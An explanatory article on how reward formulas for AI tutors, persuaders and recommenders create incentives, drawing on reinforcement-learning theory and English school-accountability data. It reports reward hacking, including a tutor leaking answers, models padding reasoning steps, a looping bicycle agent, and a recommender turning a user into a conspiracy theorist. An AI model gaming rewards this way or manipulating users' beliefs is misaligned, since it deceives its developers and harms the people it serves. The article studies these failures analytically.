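# Rewarding AI for changing people: learning gains, belief shifts, engagement and the incentives they create

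## What does it mean to reward an AI for changing a person?

Developers train some AI systems with rewards that depend on how much a person changes. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a rule scores the outcome, and training adjusts the system so that its scores tend to rise. The score often measures a piece of work, such as whether a program runs, but in the cases treated here it measures a change in a person. A tutoring system scores higher when a student improves, a persuasion system when a listener's opinion moves, and a recommender system (software that picks which posts, videos or products to show) when an occasional visitor becomes a regular one. As has long been true in education, nobody can observe a skill or a belief directly, and there is usually more than one way to raise the score.

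Suppose a student gets 40% of a test right before a lesson with a tutor and 70% after it. The student may have learned something. But the first test may have understated what the student already knew, because the student was tired or misread the format, or because the tutor stood to gain from a low first score and encouraged one. The tutor may also have given away answers that came up again in the second test. Or the student may have been able to solve the problems after the lesson but will be back at 40% by next week. A reward that depends only on the two scores is the same in all of these cases.

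### The basic terms

The *reward function* is the rule for calculating the reward from what happened, here by subtracting the first score from the second. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions, which here means deciding what the tutor writes next, given the conversation so far. Nobody writes the policy by hand. Training adjusts it toward whatever raised the reward, so if the system comes across a trick during training that the designers never thought of, that trick can end up in the policy as easily as good teaching.

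The *human state* is what is true of the person at a given moment (skills, beliefs, preferences, habits). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similarly broad concept, the "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how a person evaluates the AI's actions, including emotions. The *measure* is the test, survey, click count or model estimate used as a proxy for the state. The *baseline* is the measurement at the start, and the *post-test* is the one at the end.

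An experiment in *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) has all of these parts. The researchers trained language models to tutor mathematics. The student was also a language model, which they kept fixed throughout. The tutor saw the problem and the conversation, and had to infer what the student knew from what it wrote. The researchers scored the student by its share of correct answers over sixteen attempts at a problem. They measured the baseline before the conversation, so the tutor could not lower it. The post-test came after a conversation of at most 22 turns and used a variant of the taught problem.

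A measure can partly capture something other than the state it stands for. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a persuader against a simulated listener and estimated the listener's "belief" after every turn from three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The other two ask whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries and whether the persuader is persuasive. These two measure the listener's opinion of the persuader, which might improve without much change in the listener's view of the proposal.

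The *horizon* is the number of future steps of reward that training takes into account. The *discount factor* is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. In a toy example from Carroll and colleagues, the best policy depends on the horizon. A system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob as he is now would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. The best policy is to leave Bob alone if the horizon is one step, but to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories if it is longer than two.

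### Level and change

A designer can reward a level ("the student scores 0.70") or a change ("the student's score rose by 0.30"). Several systems that seem intended to change the user reward a level. *RLVER* (2025) describes a method for training empathetic chatbots in which a simulated user has an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the reward is the final score divided by the maximum. A user who starts out cheerful and stays that way therefore produces a high reward. In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (2025), the reward is a simulated patient's exam score at the end of a session about a hospital discharge note, regardless of what the patient understood beforehand. *EIBench* (2026), on managing a simulated user's emotions, uses both kinds of reward, one for the state in which the conversation ends and another at every turn for making the user less upset or more willing to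 engage.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used both measures in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They trained a tutor on a level (the share of attempts the student got right after the conversation) but reported its success as a change (that share minus the share before the conversation).

For a single student, rewarding the final score and rewarding the change in score rank the possible conversations the same way, provided the baseline is already on record and the tutor cannot pick its students. The baseline of 0.40 is then a constant, and subtracting it from every conversation's reward leaves their order unchanged. Liu and colleagues observe that the shared starting belief cancels out in their training method, which compares several conversations that start from the same scenario. Switching from level to change therefore does not, by itself, discourage a tutor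 from leaking answers. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor without any penalty for leaking, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, and it also produced the largest before-and-after improvement of any tutor they trained, 36.2 percentage points.

Level rewards and change rewards create different incentives when the starting point can vary. If a tutoring system can influence which students it gets, a level reward encourages it to select students who are already good, while a change reward encourages it to select students with room to improve (how strongly depends on the formula). If the system can influence the first measurement, a change reward also gives it a reason to keep that score low, which a level reward does not.

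### Why designers choose change

The main reason is to assign credit correctly, a problem England's school league tables have long faced. One official measure, Attainment 8, adds up a pupil's results across eight qualifications at age 16. Another, Progress 8, compares those results with the pupil's test results at age 11. Leckie and Goldstein, in *Should we adjust for pupil background in school value-added models?*, note that schools' average scores largely reflect what their pupils had already achieved on arrival. A school that admits strong pupils will therefore look good on Attainment 8 almost regardless of its teaching. Progress 8 is meant to count only the progress pupils make after they arrive.

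That attempt depends heavily on when the baseline is measured, because a gain reflects the work of everyone involved between the two measurements. According to the Department for Education's *Secondary accountability measures* (2025), the department could not calculate Progress 8 for the academic years 2024–25 and 2025–26 because the pandemic stopped the age-11 tests in 2020 and 2021. It published the attainment figures with a caution about their limits. George Leckie and Lucy Prior, in the University of Bristol's *Progress 8 cannot be calculated for 2025 and 2026*, tried the obvious substitute, the tests pupils take at age 7, on the 2019 results. A third of schools changed performance band, and a fifth moved 500 places or more in the national table. The substitute covers nine years of a child's progress, only five of them in secondary school, so it combines the effects of the secondary school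 and its feeder primary schools.

Liu and colleagues give the same reason for rewarding their persuader for the change in belief. Some listeners are partly convinced before the persuader says anything, and a reward for the level of belief, they write, would reward it for a receptiveness it "did not create".

Rewarding change also fits the purpose of the work, since people go to a tutor, a therapist or an adviser in order to change. England's public talking-therapy service measures both change and final level, and NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance May 2026* (2026) shows how far the two can diverge. "Reliable improvement" means that a patient's questionnaire scores improved significantly between the first and the last, and 68.6% of the 50,884 finished courses of treatment reached it. "Recovery" means that a patient who started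 above the threshold for a clinical case finished below it, and 50.7% of eligible courses did so. The published counts imply that in at least 9,344 courses the patient began as a clinical case, improved significantly and was still a clinical case at the end. Judged only by final level, these courses would count as failures. In another 1,279, the patient crossed the threshold without a significant improvement, presumably after starting close to it. NHS England has one target for improvement (68%) and another for improvement and recovery together (50%), which seems a sensible hedge.

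None of this shows that the teacher or therapist caused the change. Students pick things up elsewhere, and people who seek therapy at a low point often recover somewhat on their own. To isolate the effect of the teaching or therapy, a researcher needs a comparison case. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) included a control group in its study of AI persuasion. Participants in that group might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid, chat with the AI about whether dogs are better than cats, then rate the first claim again. Persuasion did not cause any change between those two ratings. A reward computed from one person's before and after scores doesn't correct for such changes.

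### Skills, beliefs and engagement

*Skill gain* is the most straightforward target. There are right answers, and student and teacher mostly agree on which direction is up.

*Belief shift* is the change in the probability or agreement that a person gives to a claim. Moore and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100, and assigned the AI to argue for the claim if the answer was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. They counted movement toward the AI's side as positive, so someone who goes from 30 to 55 scores +25, and so does someone who goes from 80 to 55. The score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. That is fine in an experiment on how persuasion works, but a training reward calculated this way would reward an AI as much for misleading people as for informing them.

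*Engagement* is usually a level of behaviour, such as clicks, minutes or visits, and needs no baseline. It becomes a change target when a company rewards growth, retention or habit. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied users of the image-sharing platform Pinterest who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks. They looked for behaviours that preceded a jump to at least three days a week over the next two weeks, which about 4% of these users made. Saving images and following trails of related ones were among the best predictors, and the team built such behaviours into the rewards for Pinterest's recommender models. The link is observational, so people on their way to becoming regular users may simply save more.

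Chatbot companies track similar figures. OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report an internal memo from October 2025 with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A business goal like this can act as a selection pressure when a company chooses between versions of a model partly by how often test users come back, though it is not a reward function, because no training algorithm computes it.

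A system can raise engagement by changing people, whether it is rewarded for the level of engagement or for an increase in it. A video service can find better videos for a viewer, or it can gradually make the viewer want more of what it offers. Carroll and colleagues point out that an engagement reward counts each click from the standpoint of the person at that moment, even if earlier recommendations have changed that person. Machine learning researchers call a change that a system causes in the people or data it encounters *auto-induced distributional shift*.

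### What a system can shape

A system rewarded in any of these ways can affect the measurement, the person, or the course of the change. The understated baseline and the leaked answer both change the measurement without changing the person's skill.

Shaping the person is a much broader category. It includes real learning and beliefs that shift on good evidence, but also a taste for conspiracy theories and a habit of asking the chatbot before thinking. These are all real changes in the person's state, and a perfectly accurate measure would register every one.

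The course of the change means its timing, its order and how long it lasts, as with the student who falls back to 0.40 by next week. Moore and colleagues found that about half of their participants barely moved, while the rest shifted a good deal early in the conversation and then partly drifted back, so the size of the effect depends on when the researcher asks. Liu and colleagues saw that a persuader rewarded only for belief change could keep making the listener feel better indefinitely and never ask for a decision, so they added a reward for the final decision. The tutors that Macina and colleagues trained did less of what teachers call fading, or gradually withdrawing help, as training went on. The benefits of fading arrive after the single-problem conversation ends, so the reward does not count them.

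Influencing people is often the purpose of the product, so an incentive to do it is not a fault in itself. Carroll and colleagues observe that the mathematics of Bob's case can also describe influence that looks desirable. For example, if we replace the conspiracy theories with morning runs that Bob hates at first and later would not want to skip, the same −100 and +100 describe a good coach.

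## How does the formula for change decide what pays?

A tutor tests a student before the first exercise and again after each of three exercises, and the scores are 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.70. The changes are +0.10, −0.05 and +0.25. They add up to 0.30, which is also the last score minus the first. The middle scores always drop out like this, because each of them enters the sum twice, with a plus sign as the end of one step and with a minus sign as the start of the next. With x₀ for the baseline and xₙ for the post-test,

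(x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₀.

So if the reward is the sum of the step-by-step changes, with no discounting, the tutor can raise it only by raising the last score or lowering the first. If the tutor can't affect the first score, rewarding the sum creates the same incentive as rewarding the final score, just as it did with only two tests. A tutor that drills a skill from 0.4 to 0.7, lets it lapse to 0.4 and drills it back up to 0.7 earns 0.3 in total, so the lapse and reteaching add nothing to its reward. Measuring each step still helps the training algorithm identify which exercise helped, but it adds no new incentive.

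New incentives appear when the tutor can lower the baseline or when the formula's terms don't cancel. The formulas differ even in the simple case of a student whose skill can move back and forth between 0.4 and 0.7, perhaps because the tutor drills the skill intensively and then neglects it.

### Counting only the gains

Students have bad weeks, so a designer may choose not to punish a tutor for setbacks and count every drop in a student's score as zero. The tutor then earns 0.3 each time the score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and falls back. Five of these cycles earn 1.5 and leave the student where they started. Honest teaching that raises the score from 0.4 to the maximum of 1.0 earns only 0.6, while the reward from repeating the cycle has no limit.

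The best-known case is from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learning agent to keep a bicycle upright and drive it to a goal. An extra reward that looked reasonable led the agent to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. By the cancellation argument, a loop can produce a net gain only if the agent loses less reward for riding away from the goal than it gains for riding toward it. The tutor's situation is the same, with skill in place of distance.

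If the designer counts the absolute size of each change, a decline earns as much as an equal gain, so one cycle earns 0.6 and five earn 3.0. This formula also rewards simply making the student worse, so a drop from 0.4 to 0 earns 0.4. Nobody would choose it for a mathematics tutor, but it is a more natural choice for someone who wants to know how much a conversation moves people's opinions and has no view on which direction is right, unless they score the opinions for accuracy instead.

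Both formulas also turn measurement error into reward. On a test of sixteen attempts, like that of Macina and colleagues, a student who learns nothing and gets half right on average will often score 0.4 on one test and 0.6 on the next. If a tutor retested this student nine times after the baseline and counted only the rises, luck alone would produce a reward of about 0.63 on average, slightly more than the honest tutor gets for taking a student from 0.4 to 1.0. Macina and colleagues did not reward their tutor this way. With plain differences, the lucky rises and unlucky falls would cancel except for the error in the first and last scores.

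A company can also count only gains by accident. Suppose it rewards the tutor for each session's post-test score minus a baseline measured at the start of that session. The student rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on Monday, falls back to 0.4 by the next Monday, and rises again. Five such sessions earn the tutor 1.5, because the forgetting happens between sessions and is never subtracted. Using each post-test score as the next session's baseline would subtract the forgetting from the tutor's reward, but past results would then set the next target.

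A similar problem has arisen in training language models to reason. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a second model to score each step of a solution for correctness, and added the sum of these scores to a reward for the right final answer. This rewards the level of each step's score, so more steps mean more reward. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One padded solution collected a total of about 146, and training on the step scores gave lower accuracy than training on the final answer alone. One of the two remedies they tried rewards change instead, replacing each step's score with the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. Padding then can't raise the total without limit, and training became stable.

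But the formula has to subtract in the right place. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that also learned to exploit summed step scores, by writing more "thinking" steps and fewer attempts at a solution. The training method scored each answer relative to other answers to the same question, and one version subtracted their average step reward at every step. Subtracting a baseline once takes the same amount from every answer, but this version took more from answers with more steps, so the model ended up writing one enormous step.

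### What discounting does

Plain differences no longer cancel if the designer discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 0.3 counts in full, but losing it one step later subtracts only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The tutor receives a net reward of 0.03 for a gain that did not last.

This does not make cycling the best policy. Going back and forth forever earns about 0.16 in total, while bringing the student to 0.7 and keeping them there earns 0.30. This is because the discounted sum equals a weighted average of all the scores after the baseline, minus the baseline score. The weights are 0.1 for the next score, 0.09 for the one after, 0.081 for the third and so on, with the last score getting the remaining weight. The tutor is therefore rewarded for high scores throughout, especially early ones, rather than only for the final score.

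That favours cramming. A tutor that lifts the student to 0.7 at once earns 0.3 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or 0.123, even if the gain vanishes after five steps. A tutor whose slower method produces a permanent gain of the same size nine steps later earns 0.3 × 0.9⁹, or 0.116. The order of ups and downs matters as well. If a student first gets worse by 0.3, say because the tutor is taking apart a misconception, and recovers at the next step, the tutor earns −0.03, compared with 0.03 for a rise followed by a fall of the same size.

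### Potential-based shaping

The standard way to restore the cancellation comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. They were working on *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards for progress so that a system learns faster. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, presents it, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like height on a map. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

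F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The only difference from a plain change is that the formula multiplies the new value by γ before it subtracts the old one.

If the potential Φ is the student's skill and the discount factor γ is 0.9, raising the skill from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23. The drop back to 0.4 earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.34, discounted to −0.306 because it comes one step later. The whole cycle therefore earns −0.076. Leaving the student at 0.4 for two steps also earns −0.076 (−0.04 for the first step and −0.036 for the second), so cycling earns the tutor no more than doing nothing. After n steps, the discounted total is always γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel.

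The totals below cover ten steps. The honest tutor brings the student to 0.7 in the first step and 1.0 in the second, then keeps them there.

| Formula | Honest teaching from 0.4 to 1.0 | Five cycles between 0.4 and 0.7 | Student stays at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain change, no discounting | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Gains only, no discounting | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Absolute change, no discounting | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0 |
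| Plain change, discounted at 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Potential-based change, discounted at 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

The negative numbers in the last row are not a problem, because training depends on which behaviour is rewarded more, and honest teaching still gets the higher reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the shaping reward added is also optimal without it. Wiewiora's result helps explain why. Many learning algorithms keep a table estimating how much future reward each action will bring. Wiewiora showed that a learner with shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as a learner without them whose estimates started out higher by the potential. Shaping therefore works like a first guess about which states are good, which experience can correct.

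A robotics engineer wants a guess that cancels out, because the engineer has a separate reward for the real task. If the student's progress is itself the task, a tutor's designer doesn't want this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential added by the step before, and that the last state of an episode must have a potential of zero because no later step can take it back. If the designer follows that advice with a tutor whose only reward is the student's gain, the total is −0.4 whatever the tutor does, so the tutor has nothing to learn from. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) treats the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) as a bias that comes from cutting training off after a finite number of steps. For the tutor, that term is the only place where the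 student's final skill enters the reward, so the designer has to keep it or reward the final test separately.

If the tutor decides when a session ends, keeping the discount also gives it an incentive to stop early. A final score of 0.70 after five steps is worth 0.9⁵ × 0.70 = 0.41, while a final score of 0.80 after eight steps is worth only 0.9⁸ × 0.80 = 0.34. Fixing the session length or dropping the discount removes this incentive.

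The guarantee also has a condition that is easy to break in practice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical theorem covers a potential that stays the same over time, while in current systems the sources of guidance often change during training. Suppose the "test" is a model that estimates the student's skill from the conversation, and the developers update it halfway through. Before the update, the student's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so the tutor earns 0.3. The updated model puts the same student at 0.6. If the next change is counted from 0.6, a return to 0.7 earns another 0.1, and the tutor has 0.4 in total for a rise of 0.3. Subtracting the original estimate of 0.7, instead of recalculating it with the updated model, prevents this.

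### Dividing by the room for improvement

The formulas so far treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 as equal. Many teachers would object that a student at 0.8 has less left to gain. *Normalised gain* accounts for this by dividing the gain by the room left above the baseline.

Normalised gain became well known in physics teaching through *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998). Hake collected results from 62 introductory physics courses in high schools, colleges and universities, where 6,542 students had answered questions about the concepts of mechanics before and after the course. Average pre-test scores ranged from 18% to 71%. Courses with higher pre-test scores tended to have higher final scores (a correlation of +0.55) but smaller raw gains (−0.49), so neither measure allowed a fair comparison. Normalised gain was almost uncorrelated with pre-test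 scores (+0.02). It averaged 0.23 in the 14 courses built on lectures and routine exercises, and 0.48 in the 48 courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback. Instructors had volunteered much of the data, which Hake expected to favour successful courses, so the gap between the two kinds of course is less certain than the pattern in the correlations.

Normalised gain is a good reward in some respects, because understating a student's baseline inflates it proportionally less than it inflates raw gain. A student who goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a perfect score (0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50). If the tutor can get the baseline recorded as 0.20, the same student appears to have closed 0.625 of the gap (0.50 / 0.80). The reward rises by a quarter with no extra teaching, whereas raw gain would rise by two thirds, from 0.30 to 0.50. The benefit of a false baseline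 also shrinks as the final score rises, and disappears at a final score of 1.0, because the student has then closed the whole gap wherever they started.

Near the top of the scale, one lucky guess can produce a large normalised gain. On a test with fifty questions, a student who gets 48 right and then 49 has a gain of 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.50. The student who went from 0.40 to 0.70 had to get fifteen more questions right for the same gain. Bad luck can have an even larger effect, because normalised gain can't rise above 1 but has no comparable lower limit. A student who drops from 49 right answers to 47 scores −2. For a student with a perfect baseline, the formula divides by zero.

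Hake's definition avoids much of this by using class averages. Suppose one student in a class of two goes from 0.40 to 0.70 and the other falls from 0.98 to 0.92. The class average rises from 0.69 to 0.81, a normalised gain of 0.39. The students' individual gains are 0.50 and −3, which average −1.25. An AI tutor that teaches one student per conversation and is rewarded at the end of each has only the individual gains, so a few students near the ceiling can outweigh the rest.

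Normalised gains over several tests also don't add up to the gain from a single test. Taking a student from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.50 with one test at the end. With tests at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the three gains are 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25, which total 0.62, so a tutor that controls the testing schedule can earn more by testing more often. It would still lose by cycling the student between 0.4 and 0.7, since the rise earns 0.50 and the fall loses 1.00. A designer could remove the effect of the schedule, though not the problem at the ceiling, by rewarding the reduction in the logarithm of the room left. Halving the room from 0.6 to 0.3 then earns log 2, or about 0.69, by any route, because the middle terms cancel again.

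### Gains without any teaching

Baseline scores reflect luck as well as skill. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.7 and an average score of 0.5, and a school sends the pupils who scored 0.3 to a tutor. More of these pupils had a bad day than a good one, so their expected score on a retest without any teaching is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.36. The tutor's records will show a gain of 0.06 that the tutor did not cause. Similarly, pupils picked for scoring 0.7 should fall to 0.64. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

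Spurious rises and falls in score average out across all pupils. A fixed group of low scorers shows a net spurious gain, but that gain is the same however the tutor teaches, so it makes the tutor look better than it is without changing which way of teaching earns the most reward. It creates an incentive only when the tutor can influence which pupils it gets.

Belief studies can have the same problem. Because the AI in Moore and colleagues' study argued against whichever side a participant started on, drift toward the middle of the scale counts as persuasion. People who answered 30 or 80 partly on a whim will probably answer closer to the middle next time. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7 and an average of 50, they would move by 6 and 9 points respectively without hearing any argument. The study's control group lets the researchers separate persuasion from this drift.

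### The dispute over change scores

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"—or Should We?*, concluded that gain scores "are rarely useful, no matter how they may be adjusted". Their main complaint was that any error in the baseline enters the gain with its sign reversed. A first score that is low by chance inflates the gain, so picking out the fastest learners by raw gain gives people with low baselines a "spurious advantage".

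Cronbach and Furby also examined a common fix called *residual gain*, the difference between a person's final score and the score predicted from their baseline. This removes the advantage of starting low, but they did not accept it as a corrected measure of progress because the predictable part it discards usually includes real learning. They added that people who beat the prediction may have been lucky.

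Another objection was that the two scores may measure different things. In studies of people practising a physical coordination task, early scores depended largely on how quickly someone understood the instructions, and later scores depended more on coordination. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and a rise from 0.7 to 1.0 on the same test may therefore reflect different abilities, which is a problem for any formula that adds them together.

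For experiments, Cronbach and Furby advised assigning people to treatments at random and comparing their final scores rather than their gains, adjusting for the baseline if that makes the comparison more precise. This agrees with the cancellation result, because final scores are enough to show which treatment is better if the treatment cannot affect the baseline.

Defenders of gain scores mostly argued that the critics had chosen unfavourable numbers. The textbook formula for the reliability of a gain assumes that scores are equally spread out and equally reliable at both tests. Under those assumptions, the reliability is (r − c) / (1 − c), where r is the reliability of each test and c is the correlation between them. With r = 0.7 and c = 0.6 this gives 0.25, so only a quarter of the variation in measured gains would come from real differences in how much people gained. Williams and Zimmerman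 (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, object that equal spread is close to the worst case and that effective teaching usually changes the spread. Students who all know little at the start may end up far apart. If scores are twice as spread out at the post-test and everything else stays the same, the reliability of the gain rises from 0.25 to 0.42. They also note that errors on two tests taken close together tend to go the same way. A student who is tired for both tests loses points on both, and the subtraction removes part of the loss. This helps when measuring gains from AI tutors, which often test a student twice within the same hour.

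Reliability may be the wrong concern. If every student gained 0.2, the reliability of the gains would be zero because there would be no real differences between students, but the average gain would still be a good measure of the teaching. John Overall similarly argues in *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve* that the low reliability of difference scores should not worry researchers testing whether a treatment produces change. When groups were not randomly assigned and already differ at the start, he considers difference scores the better way to control for those differences.

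Training an AI system is closer to testing a treatment than to picking out the fastest learners, because the algorithm compares the average rewards of different behaviours over many conversations. Random error in the gains makes this slower and more expensive, but it does not favour one behaviour over another. The error from low baselines that Cronbach and Furby complained about matters much more, because it depends on who the student is. A tutor that can steer toward students who have just had a bad test will collect the extra 0.06 from each of them, and training will reinforce the steering just as it would good teaching.

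## How can measurements of progress be gamed?

Long before AI tutors existed, schools and teachers had reasons to understate first scores and overstate last ones. Some of the best evidence on first scores comes from England, where for years the same assessment was the first score for some schools and the last score for others.

### The age-7 baseline

Most English primary schools are "all-through" schools, which teach children from the age of 4 or 5 until 11. In some places, an infant school teaches children up to 7 and a separate junior school takes over. Progress to age 11 was measured from assessments at age 7, so low results at 7 left an all-through primary more room to show progress. An infant school looked better with high results, because these were the last before the children left. A junior school had to accept the infant school's results as its baseline.

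Pembroke (2026) explains in *The Mechanics of Progress* that the Department for Education currently sorts pupils into 19 groups by their age-7 results and compares each pupil's age-11 score with the national average for that group. A school's progress score is the average of these differences. If a teacher's low judgement puts a child in a lower group, the child's score is compared with a lower average, which raises the school's progress score.

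Schools are compared with one another, so one school's low baselines affect the rest. If every primary marked its 7-year-olds down by the same amount, the group averages would shift too, and no primary would gain on another. But a primary that marked accurately while the others marked low would look worse than it was, and so would a junior school whose pupils arrived with generous marks.

Junior schools regularly complained that infant schools were inflating the age-7 results. FFT Education Datalab, which analyses English school data, investigated and found that junior schools' pupils made relatively poor progress from 7 to 11, while infant schools' pupils made suspiciously good progress from 5 to 7. Over the whole period from 5 to 11, however, separate infant and junior schools were no more or less effective than all-through primaries. That longer comparison doesn't use the age-7 score,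 so the difference seemed to come from the score itself and not from the teaching.

Until 2003, external markers graded the age-7 tests, and infant schools had only slightly higher results than all-through primaries. Then schools began to assess their own pupils, and the gap grew much wider. FFT Education Datalab found that all-through primaries had begun to judge their pupils lower, and found little sign that infant schools had begun to inflate their results. It also found that when infant schools became all-through primaries in local reorganisations, their pupils' impressive progress up to age 7 faded.

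*Infant school KS1 assessments more generous than primaries’* (2018), in the education magazine Tes, describes a later analysis by the same group, covering 2,400 schools and 100,000 pupils ("KS1" is key stage 1, which ends at age 7). The analysis compared children with the same test score. When a child scored below the expected standard, teachers in infant schools were more likely than teachers in primaries to judge that the child had met it. So infant schools' higher results did not come only from having stronger pupils.

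It is harder to tell which schools' judgements were wrong. A school that converts from infant to primary loses a reason to mark generously and gains a reason to mark harshly at the same time, so its results could have fallen because it inflated them before the change or because it understated them afterwards. The 2018 comparison can't separate these explanations either. The main evidence against the primary schools is therefore that their results changed after 2003, while those of infant schools mostly did not.

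FFT Education Datalab does not call these low judgements cheating, because assessing young children is highly subjective and a teacher may simply stop giving them the benefit of the doubt. The gap was widest among high attainers, where teachers in primaries had become cautious about awarding Level 3. Headteachers blamed the official formula, which treated every 7-year-old at Level 3 as equally advanced, even those who had barely reached it. Jill Berry, a former headteacher, added that a high result at 7 raises the target for colleagues who teach the child later, a form of the ratchet effect.

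Teachers may also have understood Level 3 differently. It was supposed to mean the same thing at any age, but someone who works alongside teachers of 11-year-olds may expect more advanced work for it than someone who works only with infants. This could also explain the results at the converted schools, because their staff began working with older children when the schools converted. It could even explain the divergence after 2003, since external marking would have hidden any such difference in standards. Results changed with the marker and the setting, but this evidence can't separate the effect of the incentive from that of a different view of the standard.

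### A trial of the reception baseline

The government later planned to measure progress from reception, the first year of school, so that primary schools would get credit for the years before age 7. This gave the Department for Education a chance to test the effect of the incentive directly. Its *Reception baseline research* (2015) describes a randomised trial that the department ran with Durham University's Centre for Evaluation and Monitoring in autumn 2014.

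The trial covered 5,368 pupils in 153 schools, all of which had used the centre's test before. The researchers told 78 schools, chosen at random, that the department would use the results to hold schools to account. They told the other 75, which took the same test, that it was only for teaching and learning.

Pupils averaged 61.8 marks in the accountability group and 64.5 in the other, a gap of 2.7 marks, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The accountability group scored 4.2% lower in maths and 4.8% lower in reading, but only 1.2% lower in phonics. Differences in intake probably don't explain this. The accountability group had slightly fewer poor children, fewer children learning English as an additional language and fewer with special educational needs, and these children tend to score lower.

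If the 5,368 pupils had been an independent random sample, the gap would have been statistically significant. But children in the same school share a neighbourhood, a teacher and often the adult who gives them the test. About 12% of the variation in scores lay between schools, and the average school had 35 pupils in the trial. The standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + 0.121 × (35.1 − 1) = 5.13,

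so the trial had about as much information as one with 1,050 unrelated pupils. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was then 2.7 ± 3.5 marks, which runs from 0.8 marks in the unexpected direction to 6.2 in the expected one. The trial did not establish that the message lowered scores, and it did not rule out an effect twice as large as the one it observed.

Independent testers from Durham retested 250 of the pupils later. If harsher marking had caused the whole gap, pupils in the accountability group should have gained about 2.7 marks more than the others by the second test. They gained 0.6 more (13.0 against 12.4), but 250 pupils were too few to tell this apart from chance. The stakes were also low, since schools could not adopt an official baseline until September 2015. A school that expected its scores to count might respond more strongly.

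The companion study, *Reception baseline research* (Lynch, Bamforth and Sims, 2015), asked staff what their schools would do once the baseline was official. Of about 214 schools that expected to use it, 27% would definitely test children earlier in the term than before, and another 29% might. Only six schools would definitely change how much support they gave children during the test, and 15 might. Few of the staff interviewed expected more cautious marking. At the time, schools were going to choose from several approved tests. One teacher predicted that people would look for "the hardest one so that they will get a low score" and admitted to being willing to do the same.

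People probably underreport their own plans to game a measure, so the low figures for support and marking are weaker evidence than the high figure for earlier testing. But the plans to test earlier may have had little to do with gaming. Of 81 schools in the Durham trial that answered the survey, 20 had tested earlier that autumn, 11 in the accountability group and 9 in the other. The centre had given every school the same deadline of 10 October, which may fully explain the earlier testing.

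### Marking low and starting late

Testing early can even make the measurement more accurate. Suppose a child would score 0.30 on arriving at school, 0.36 after six weeks of ordinary teaching, and 0.80 at the end of primary school. If the baseline test is in the sixth week, the measured gain is 0.44. If it is on the first day, the measured gain is 0.50, which includes the 0.06 the child learned at school during those six weeks.

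A teacher can inflate the gain measured from a sixth-week test in two ways. The first is to teach normally but record the child's score as 0.30 instead of 0.36, which raises the reported gain from 0.44 to 0.50. The second is to hold back the teaching until after the test, so that the child really does score 0.30. If the lost weeks reduce the final score slightly, to 0.79, the gain is 0.49. The school then reports 0.05 more progress than it would with honest teaching, though the child has learned less. Normalised gain would shrink this advantage but not remove it, since delayed teaching would score 0.70 and honest teaching 0.69.

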